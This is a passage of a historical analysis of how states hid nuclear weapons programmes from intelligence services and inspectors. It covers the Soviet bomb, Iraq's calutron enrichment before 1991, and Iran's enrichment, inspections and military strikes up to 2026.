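American analysts first estimated, in October 1946, that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 their estimate had become less accurate, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They issued the same forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, a CIA paper repeated the 1953 date as late as 20 September, three weeks after the test.

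The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a few months. That is roughly defensible for the earliest date, which was about ten months off, but the most probable date was off by nearly four years.

The analysts had relied too heavily on prewar geological surveys, from which they concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium ore for a big programme. They kept to this conclusion despite strong evidence against it. In January 1947 informants reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and Steury says that so much of it could have had no other purpose. The CIA calculated that it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

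In one paper of June 1947 they came close to the right date. They assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had in December 1942, and might then move at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a single bomb, only four months after the actual test. They treated that date as a worst case and did not believe it.

### How the air gave the test away

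On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska carried paper filters to catch radioactive dust, and they came back contaminated. This was the 112th alert from the Air Force's new detection system. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed volcanoes and stray gases from Hanford among the possible explanations.

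More flights followed. The British sampled the air north of Scotland, and the US Navy checked rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington, D.C. Scientists worked out from the mixture of radioactive products that the source was a plutonium bomb that had gone off between 27 and 30 August. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

Burr writes that Stalin was probably stunned, because he had not known that the Americans could detect the test. Their detection system had been operating routinely only since that spring. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid pushing the United States into building more weapons, which is what its discovery did. In 1950 a major policy review called for a huge increase in American military spending. But the Soviet Union had broken no agreement, so it faced no inspections or sanctions, and the filters had revealed the bomb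 only after it was finished, when it was too late to stop the factories that had made it.

### How much the spies saved

The bomb tested in Kazakhstan was essentially an American design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Theodore Hall, another physicist there, supplied the design independently. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) ordered two bombs, RDS-1 and RDS-2, counterparts of the American plutonium bomb and the Hiroshima uranium bomb respectively. In 1992 the chief designer, Yulii Khariton, publicly admitted that the first bomb was a copy. He thought any other choice would have been irresponsible at the time.

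In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, and Soviet scientists had a translation by the end of the year. According to Shamberg, the report led the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method of enriching uranium. It left out important details, but thousands of engineers could learn from it, unlike the stolen papers, which very few people on the project were allowed to know existed.

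Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Shamberg cites published Russian estimates that the American design saved a year, and Burr thinks that spying as a whole saved a year or two. The historian David Holloway estimated that without spying the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Michael Gordin, another historian, thinks it may have saved no time, because Kurchatov's scientists had to check everything in case it was a trap. At the other extreme, some former intelligence officers have called themselves the true fathers of the bomb, a claim that Khariton and his colleagues found absurd.

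Espionage seems to have saved the Soviet project about a year or two, but mobilization mattered more. Kurchatov had hundreds of secret reports in 1943 and could do very little with them until the state gave him mines, factories and tens of thousands of workers. Plutonium production, rather than the design, held up the test. The government had wanted experimental bombs by September 1947, but Chelyabinsk-40 finished the plutonium parts only at the start of August 1949, and the test followed that month. Enriched uranium took longer still, despite the spies and the Smyth Report. The diffusion plant could at first reach only 75% uranium-235, so a second plant with a 6,000-ton magnet had to finish the enrichment, and the project did not test a bomb with this uranium until 1951.

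The dates of the first reactors also suggest how the Soviet project spent its time. The Americans took 31 months from their first chain reaction to their first test. Kurchatov started his experimental reactor on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test came 32 months later. A poorer country, working in extreme secrecy with a stolen design, thus nearly matched the American pace. The project had spent the previous sixteen months, from Stalin's edict onwards, mostly gathering enough uranium and pure graphite to start the reactor.

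## Iraq before 1991: hiding from inspectors inside the treaty

Unlike the Soviet Union, which refused international inspection before it had a bomb, Iraq accepted inspection before it had a serious bomb programme. It signed the NPT in 1968, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. For most of the 1980s, Iraq was secretly developing uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site.

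### The reactor and the air strike

In 1976 Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France. It would have operated under safeguards. Iraq has always denied that it planned to use the reactor for weapons, but in 1979 its scientists calculated that the reactor could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year, according to Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli ones about four times as high. For comparison, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

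Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraq tried to buy another reactor but soon realised that it couldn't. Late that year its leaders decided to enrich uranium instead, and to keep any unsafeguarded work strictly secret. A new office under Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the programme for the rest of the decade, began work in January 1982.

### A method that needed few controlled imports

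Jaffar's programme chose electromagnetic separation, the calutron method used at the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. A 1981 Iraqi study ranked gaseous diffusion second and judged centrifuges too difficult. The programme chose the method partly to stay hidden, since the main equipment and software were not on international export control lists and Iraq could make the prototypes itself. The method also suited inexperienced engineers, because the machines have no fast-moving parts and one can break down without stopping the others. The United States had declassified much of the technology after the war. The Los Angeles Times (1991) mentions a 1958 book that explained which parts had given the Americans most trouble and how to overcome the problems. The Iraqi study also recognised that the method would require long research, high costs and a large workforce, and would waste a lot of uranium.

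Outsiders thought calutrons were obsolete, which also made them useful to a state with something to hide. Thorne was on the team that planned the first inspections after the 1991 war, and they set out to find a centrifuge enrichment programme. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, concludes that inspectors should not rule out any method.

Gaps in other countries' obligations also helped Iraq get some of the uranium it needed without reporting it. Portugal told the IAEA about its sales, but Niger and Brazil had not joined the NPT and had no duty to report theirs. According to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (1997), the agency's main account of the programme, Iraq reported one shipment from Niger but not the next, and never reported 24 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil. Iraq also extracted 109 tonnes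 of uranium from phosphate rock at a fertiliser works over six years, less than a fifth of what the plant's designers had intended.

The production sites had cover stories. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was supposedly a transformer factory, and its power cables ran underground to hide how much electricity it used. A plant near Mosul that prepared uranium for it was code-named "wax factory". In January 1989 Jaffar's organisation took the name "Petrochemical Project 3". The intelligence service ran a front company, the Technical Consultations Company, to buy equipment. Iraqi officials first told the IAEA that the service had played no part in such purchases. When inspectors produced documents, the officials said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. By their account, the company signed about thirty contracts, of which only seven were fulfilled.

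Iraq was also building a copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, 200 km north-west of Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. A Yugoslav firm built Tarmiya, but only Iraqis worked on the copy. In early 1990 the programme gave up on equipping both plants at once because it was short of trained staff even for the first.

### Foreign help and the risk of discovery

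Officials told the IAEA that Jaffar's project had avoided foreign assistance because the risk of discovery far outweighed the technical benefit. This can't be the whole truth, since the project used the Yugoslav builders and a Brazilian company supplied the plans for part of the plant near Mosul. But Jaffar's group did develop its separators largely alone.

A rival group took the opposite approach. In August 1987 the team working on gaseous diffusion left Tuwaitha for a site at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and began working on centrifuges. The team reported to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, whose arms buyers had good contacts in Germany. Through a German company, H+H Metalform, it met centrifuge experts who gave it secret drawings, components and about 160 classified reports. In 1989 some twenty Iraqis attended courses at another German firm, INTERATOM, which did not know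 why they had come. They entered classified areas and copied the layout of the centrifuge piping.

Within about three years the group had a centrifuge working on a test stand, and it planned a plant of 1,000 machines for 1994. Albright thinks the German help was essential to this progress, but it also made the work easier to notice. Tighter export controls kept the group from getting all the parts for 50 test machines, and INTERATOM cancelled its 1990 courses because the West German government had become suspicious. *Nuclear*, part of the Iraq Survey Group (ISG)'s final report on its search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, notes that the centrifuge programme's existence was known before 1991. Information about the much larger calutron programme, which was slower but more self-sufficient, surfaced only after the first post-war inspection.

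### Oak Ridge and Tarmiya side by side

Iraq used the same basic method as Y-12, so comparing the two is the closest available test of how much hiding hinders a programme. The Iraqi figures in the table come from Albright and the Iraq Survey Group.

| | Y-12 at Oak Ridge | Iraq's electromagnetic programme |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | November 1942, straight to full scale | Late 1981, starting with research |
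| Start of the plant | Ground broken in February 1943 | Building contract signed in April 1987 |
| First production machines | Trials in November 1943, official start in January 1944 | Eight installed between February and September 1990 |
| Number of machines | 1,152 | 8 of a planned 90 |
| Staff | About 125,000 on the whole Manhattan Project at its peak | Several hundred in 1982 and several thousand on the whole nuclear programme by 1991 |
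| Spending | Over $300 million on construction | About $165 million planned for Tarmiya's buildings and power supply, and over $1 billion on all enrichment methods |
| Output | About 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month in early 1945 | About 1.3 kg in total, mostly enriched to 4–7% |

Y-12 officially started eleven months after Stone & Webster broke ground. Iraq began installing the first separators at Tarmiya 34 months after signing the building contract. The unadjusted spending figures understate the gap between the two projects, because American consumer prices rose nearly sevenfold between 1943 and the late 1980s. In late-1980s dollars, Y-12's construction alone cost about $2 billion.

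Tarmiya's early output per machine was not so different from Y-12's. In November 1990, its best month, Tarmiya produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%. That is about 6 grams of uranium-235, or 0.75 grams for each of its eight separators. By the end of February 1944, a month after its official start, Y-12 had produced 200 grams at 12%, which contains 24 grams of uranium-235. If that came from a single racetrack of 96 tanks, each tank had produced 0.25 grams. The comparison favours Iraq, since 12% is harder to reach than 4% and each Iraqi separator had four beams. Still, both plants began with poor output and constant breakdowns. Groves could keep adding racetracks while his engineers fixed the faults, but Iraq had eight machines running at about 5% of their designed output and had installed none of the next seventeen by January 1991.

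Iraq had hoped for its first bomb in 1991. Albright estimates that even without the war, Tarmiya would not have made its first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium before mid-1993 if fed natural uranium, or before 1992 if fed a stock of slightly enriched uranium. He thinks a further delay of at least a year or two was likely. The finished plant was planned to make only about 15 kg a year, an amount Y-12 was making every ten weeks in early 1945.

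### What else was different

Some of this gap had little to do with hiding. The Americans were in a hurry from the start. The Smyth Report says, in a chapter reproduced as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*, that "cost in time was more important than cost in money". Iraq was also at war, with Iran from 1980 to 1988, but according to the Iraq Survey Group it took serious steps to develop its nuclear infrastructure only near the end of that war. Iraq itself said that it formally decided to build a weapon only in 1988.

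Groves also had General Electric and Westinghouse to make his equipment. Tarmiya's separators suffered from badly made vacuum parts and unreliable ion sources, and Iraq had few people with the experience to fix them. Planning was also poor. The plant near Mosul could make 105 tonnes a year of the uranium compound used in the separators, but Tarmiya at full capacity would have needed only 3. The plant ran for 72 hours in February 1990 and never restarted.

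The managers often clashed. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official, says the diffusion group moved to Rashdiya after its leader boasted to Kamel that he could enrich uranium and then failed. Hamza also says Jaffar's group made a few grams of highly enriched uranium in 1989 as a trick to quiet its critics. To make them, it ran one separator in a way that produced almost nothing. The monthly production records fit Hamza's story, since the group made no more afterwards.

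On the other hand, Iraq knew from the start that the method worked, and it could use published designs and 1980s computers. With only what the Americans knew in 1942, it would presumably have been even slower.

Hiding does seem to have slowed the programme in several ways. It favoured a laborious method and home-made parts, cut Jaffar's engineers off from most foreign expertise, and led Iraq to build a second plant that it could not staff. Export controls would have limited Iraq's purchases even if it had not tried to hide the programme. But more than five years passed between the decision to enrich uranium and the contract for Tarmiya, and for much of that time the office was a modest research group in a country fighting a costly war. Secrecy did not require such a slow start. Concealment therefore does not account for the whole eight-year wait for production machines, and the evidence does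 not support a precise estimate of its share.

### Did the Osirak strike slow Iraq down?

Jaffar told inspectors that the Israeli attack had been a good catalyst, and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it. Historians have found support for this claim, though it was also convenient for an Iraqi official because it put some of the blame on Israel. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her view that the earlier programme was basically drifting and its reactor was poorly suited to making weapons. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein responded to the attack by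 committing ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money.

Iraq already showed signs of interest in other routes. Albright reports that its scientists were studying enrichment before the attack, and Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*, claims to have discovered in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. Before June 1981, Iraq had also received about 275 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Portugal and Niger, a lot for a country whose research reactors ran on enriched fuel. Iraq reported those shipments, so they are weak evidence of a secret plan.

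The strike on Osirak could have increased Iraq's effort and still delayed its bomb. Ten years later, the larger programme had made just over a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. Tarmiya was probably still several years from making enough material for a bomb, so Braut-Hegghammer's claim that Iraq by then stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability seems too strong for that site. The length of any delay depends on what Iraq would have done with Osirak, which nobody knows. To make plutonium there, Iraq would have had to deceive the inspectors who visited the reactor. After the strike it worked in places they did not visit, so the attack probably made the programme harder to monitor, whether or not it delayed the bomb.

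### What the inspectors missed

The inspectors who came to Tuwaitha in the 1980s saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne says these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, was surprised to find a whole area where safeguards inspectors had never been. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that most of the secret development work took place there.

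The inspectors' reports were accurate about the material they covered. In November 1991 a British minister told Parliament that the IAEA had found no significant diversion of safeguarded material (Hansard, 1991). Iraq had mostly left that material alone and built a separate supply. It did cheat on a small scale, irradiating uranium in one of the inspected reactors and then secretly extracting five or six grams of plutonium.

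A far more serious violation was under way by the end of 1990. Iraq held almost 50 kg of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union, all of it under safeguards. In mid-August, two weeks after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered a crash programme to turn this fuel into a bomb within six months. The plan resembled breakout, except that Iraq did not announce it. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel on 19 and 20 November, while engineers were preparing to process it, and none was missing. The project was several months behind schedule when bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to have finished even a crude device before the summer or the end of that year.

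### How the programme came to light

After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify and dismantle the programme. In its first declaration, Iraq said it had no material usable in weapons. In its second, it listed a little more than the IAEA already knew about, and left out Tarmiya.

The first inspectors arrived in May. At Tuwaitha they found that someone had damaged some buildings further after the bombing and scattered rubble to cover traces of the work. At Tarmiya they noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which made little sense in a transformer factory. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American calutron programme then studied the inspectors' pictures of the Tarmiya buildings,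 which made it much clearer what Iraq had been doing.

The second team went after the discs, which were magnets for separators. Guards kept the team out of one military camp for three days, and the discs were gone when it got in. It then arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots during the incident, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. On 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by three methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

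In September another team seized papers on bomb design from offices in Baghdad, and Iraqi authorities held the team in a car park for several days. Iraq did not reveal the crash programme until after Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995. It then also handed over half a million pages of documents and confirmed that Rashdiya, a site coalition bombers had never found, had been the centre of the centrifuge work. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the defeated country, but they had taken more than four years to learn about one of the most dangerous parts of the programme.

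### The Additional Protocol

In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the failures of the 1980s on the assumption, shared by governments and the agency, that states which had joined the NPT would keep their promises. The inspectors' job was therefore to check what a state declared, and they had no proper way to look for what it left out.

The agency responded with a reform programme called 93+2. It could make some changes, such as taking environmental samples at sites it was inspecting, under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided. States that accept the protocol must tell the agency more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. Iraq was the main reason for the reforms, though a former inspector told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that cases in South Africa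 and North Korea were important too.

Baute argues that with these powers, inspectors would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is convincing for Tuwaitha, though Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere, as the centrifuge group did in 1987. Baute's case for the rest of the programme depends more on information. By the late 1980s there were many public clues to Iraq's intentions, and other governments had more, but nobody at the IAEA was putting them together. In its 1997 report, the agency was cautious about what even the best inspections could do. Its monitoring in Iraq by then included unannounced visits and aerial surveys, but it still could not promise to find a small set of centrifuges or weapons studies on a computer.

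## Iran: two decades of hidden and half-hidden enrichment

Most of Iraq's enrichment programme came to light within a few months of its defeat in war. Iran's came out piece by piece over more than twenty years, and after each early discovery Iran did more of its work in declared plants. By June 2025 it held enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs if enriched a little further, and it had made that uranium in places that inspectors visited regularly.

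### Small workshops, 1985–2002

Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974. Around 1985, during the war with Iraq, Iran began developing centrifuges without telling the IAEA. It got the 1970s design from a Pakistani smuggling network, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. An enrichment plant links many centrifuges into a *cascade*, in which each stage feeds the next.

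The work stayed small for a long time. Technicians tested machines at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that passed for a watch factory, and by 2002 the largest cascade they had run there had 19 centrifuges. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had admitted working on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12. The Mail & Guardian noted that four foreign countries, not named by the agency, had supplied know-how and equipment.

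Iran replied that its reporting failures were trivial and that decades of sanctions had forced it to hide some of the work, as PBS (2003) reported. The argument about sanctions has some merit. The United States had pressed suppliers for years not to sell Iran nuclear equipment even under safeguards, so an open programme would also have had trouble buying parts. But sanctions don't explain why Iran failed to report uranium it already owned, since it didn't need suppliers' cooperation to do so.

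### Natanz and the suspension

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the government was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, and Iran acknowledged that the site was for enrichment. A pilot plant there had just over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges. The underground main plant was to hold more than 50,000.

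Building Natanz in secret may not have broken any rule. The version of the reporting rule, Code 3.1, that then applied to Iran required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran's clear violations were smaller and older. It had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it for tests at Kalaye. When inspectors asked to take samples there, Iran made them wait for months and refurbished the building, but they still found traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and later analysis largely supported this.

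In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and from December it let inspectors use the wider powers of the Additional Protocol. But Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that technicians had been installing equipment at the uranium conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks. The suspension broke down in stages from August 2005. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran withdrew the inspectors' extra powers and resumed enriching. The Council ordered it to stop and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

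The suspension thus stopped Iran's enrichment for a little over two years. Enrichment then grew far faster than it ever had in secret. In the hidden years, Iran had built a cascade of 19 centrifuges. Less than four years after the restart, Natanz had 3,936 centrifuges enriching uranium and 4,756 more installed, according to the IAEA figures in Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran*.

This comparison overstates how much hiding slowed Iran. Iran used the early years to learn a difficult technology and collect parts, and it had started building Natanz before anyone exposed it. It was also at war for the first three of those years. Even so, Iran added most of its centrifuges under UN sanctions and regular inspection, which suggests that penalties slowed it less than the need to hide had.

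### The weapons work before 2003

Iran had hidden more than enrichment. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some further activities afterwards. The agency judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009.

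Much of the detail became public only in 2018, when Israel displayed papers that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The papers describe the Amad Plan, a project led by the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh to make five warheads of about ten kilotons each. Iran called them forgeries. It has always maintained that its programme is entirely peaceful, and repeated this in September 2026. That month, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) described the agency's continuing inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect come from the same early weapons work.

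American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003 because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its nuclear work. The American invasion of neighbouring Iraq that spring seems another likely reason. If the agencies were right, the discovery of an enrichment plant helped stop a weapons project that inspectors had not yet identified.

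### Fordow and the size of a hidden plant

On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the American, British and French governments publicly revealed the plant. An American official said that Washington had tracked signs of the project for years and that President Obama went public after Iran learned that Western intelligence knew about it, according to International Business Times' *Iran tells IAEA it building 2nd enrichment plant*. Inspectors visited in October and found advanced construction but no nuclear material, as World Nuclear News reported in *Safeguards frustration*.

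Iran again defended itself with the 180-day rule. In the official text reproduced in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, it argued that it could have finished the whole plant, centrifuges included, before it had to declare anything. But in 2003 it had accepted a stricter version, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old version, but the IAEA says a state cannot do this on its own. Iran also claimed to have started Fordow in the second half of 2007, after that announcement, whereas Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) says that construction began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, when the stricter version still applied.

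Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, roughly 6% of the 50,000 planned for Natanz. The United States said the plant could enrich enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. But Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculates that, at the rate Iran's centrifuges were actually running, 3,000 of them would have taken two years to enrich enough for one bomb and ten years for five. At the same rate, a finished Natanz could have enriched enough for a bomb about every six weeks.

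At full size, Natanz could also have fuelled a large power reactor for Iran's stated civilian purposes. Fordow was much too small for that, which is one reason Western governments did not believe it was civilian. Iran described it as a backup in case someone attacked Natanz. That fear was reasonable, since Natanz was later attacked, but it does not explain why Iran kept Fordow secret from inspectors.

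In practice the difference in size was smaller, because Natanz was running only 3,936 centrifuges in late 2009. Iran was short of reliable centrifuges as well as hiding places. The need to hide would have limited Iran much more once it could build and run tens of thousands of them.

### A shortcut through declared uranium

A small hidden plant becomes more dangerous if it can start with uranium that a declared plant has already enriched. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 3.5% enrichment, about one in 29 is, so the declared plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. Enriching this material to weapons grade takes a little over a quarter of the work of starting from natural uranium. By this rough calculation, Fordow would have needed about seven months instead of two years to produce enough material for its first bomb.

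Natanz had made 1,763 kg of low-enriched uranium gas by the end of October 2009, probably enough for one bomb, but the gas was under safeguards. The IAEA had made 31 unannounced inspections of the main Natanz plant since March 2007, according to IAEA (2009), and would probably have noticed if much of the gas had gone missing. Iran would then have had to keep Fordow hidden for months while other governments searched for the missing uranium.

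Exposure ended that option, but Iran kept building Fordow under safeguards. *Sept. 2011 IAEA Iran Report* (Crail, 2011) noted that by September 2011 Iran was installing centrifuges there and planning to make more uranium enriched to 20%. Production at that level started there around the end of the year. The plant was no longer secret, but the mountain still protected its centrifuges from most bombs. Iran could now build up a stock close to weapons grade while inspectors watched.

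### The 2015 deal and what followed

Sanctions, above all on oil and banking, brought Iran to a wider agreement with six powers in July 2015. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. It also agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of the gas, and enrich nothing at Fordow. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mines onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a hidden plant would have needed its own secret supply of uranium and parts. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months.

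President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and that the agency lost access to the centrifuge workshops. In April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, which no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has done. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week.

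American intelligence agencies also thought in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran's programme was by then half-hidden. Inspectors knew how much uranium it had enriched, but had been unable to count its new centrifuges for four years.

### Sabotage and killings

Opponents of the programme also tried to slow it by force, and the plants Iran had declared gave them fixed targets. The best-known attack was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some failed. Albright's institute estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 machines. In 2012 The New York Times reported an Obama administration estimate that the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. That estimate may be too high, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within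 months and Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

Later attacks had mixed results. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, and Iranian officials admitted that it would delay the work. Another attack cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, and intelligence officials told The New York Times that restoring production could take nine months. But Iran began enriching uranium to 60% within a week.

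Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush near Tehran in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel for all these deaths. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more than a dozen other scientists, including Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bomb in 2010 and later run the country's nuclear agency. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how long the killings delayed the programme. They probably did little to slow enrichment, which by then employed a large trained workforce. They may have done more harm to weapons design, where few people had experience.

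### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States joined them on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years.

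The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. In September the two sides reached an agreement in Cairo on bringing the inspectors back, but UN sanctions returned the same month. Iran ended the agreement that November, after ten weeks, when the board passed another resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war that was still unsettled by mid-November. A memorandum in June raised hopes of new inspections (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but Iran kept the bombed sites closed.

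On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China, which can veto any penalties, voted against. Iran's ambassador said that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". Four Western powers replied that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman denied any breach and blamed the attacks for the dispute (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). At the board's next meeting, on 19 November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

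### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives the usual figure of ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can say for certain where this uranium is or how much survived. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

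Iran refuses to give up its enriched uranium. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran would not send "a single atom" of it abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks with the United States had stalled over the stockpile.

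With this stock, Iran could hide a much smaller plant. Enriching uranium from 60% to weapons grade takes only about 1% of the work needed to get there from natural uranium. At the rate of Iran's 2009 machines, 300 centrifuges could make enough for one bomb in about three months. Fordow would have needed ten times as many centrifuges and eight times as long. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon. It would also need working centrifuges, which nobody outside the country has been able to count since 2021.

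### What outsiders found, and when

| Activity | Started | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge research | About 1985 | Iran admitted it in 2003, after the exposure of Natanz |
| Laser enrichment | About 1991 | Iran admitted it in 2003 |
| Organised weapons work | By the late 1990s | In pieces from 2004, with many details only in 2018 |
| Natanz | About 2001 | An exile group announced it in August 2002 |
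| Fordow | Between 2002 and 2006 | Western governments revealed it in September 2009 |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Unknown | Iran declared it in June 2025 |

Outsiders found Natanz and Fordow, the two big construction projects, before either had enriched any uranium. Exiles and intelligence services provided the first leads on both plants, and inspectors then established what was there. The laboratory work stayed hidden much longer, and centrifuge research went unreported for about 18 years. Samples helped inspectors check Iran's account of Kalaye, but they had to know about the building before they could take any.

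The table can include only what somebody eventually found or Iran chose to declare, so it probably makes detection look better than it is. Even a declaration may not reveal much. The IAEA lists the Isfahan plant among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), dated 13 November, reports that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

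## South Africa and North Korea: staying outside the treaty, or leaving it

Iran was a member of the NPT the whole time it was hiding its nuclear work. South Africa built its bombs before it joined the treaty, and North Korea tested its first bomb after announcing that it had left. Neither had inspectors at its weapons plants while it was making weapons, but both still had to deal with satellites, sanctions and foreign pressure.

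### A public plant with a secret purpose

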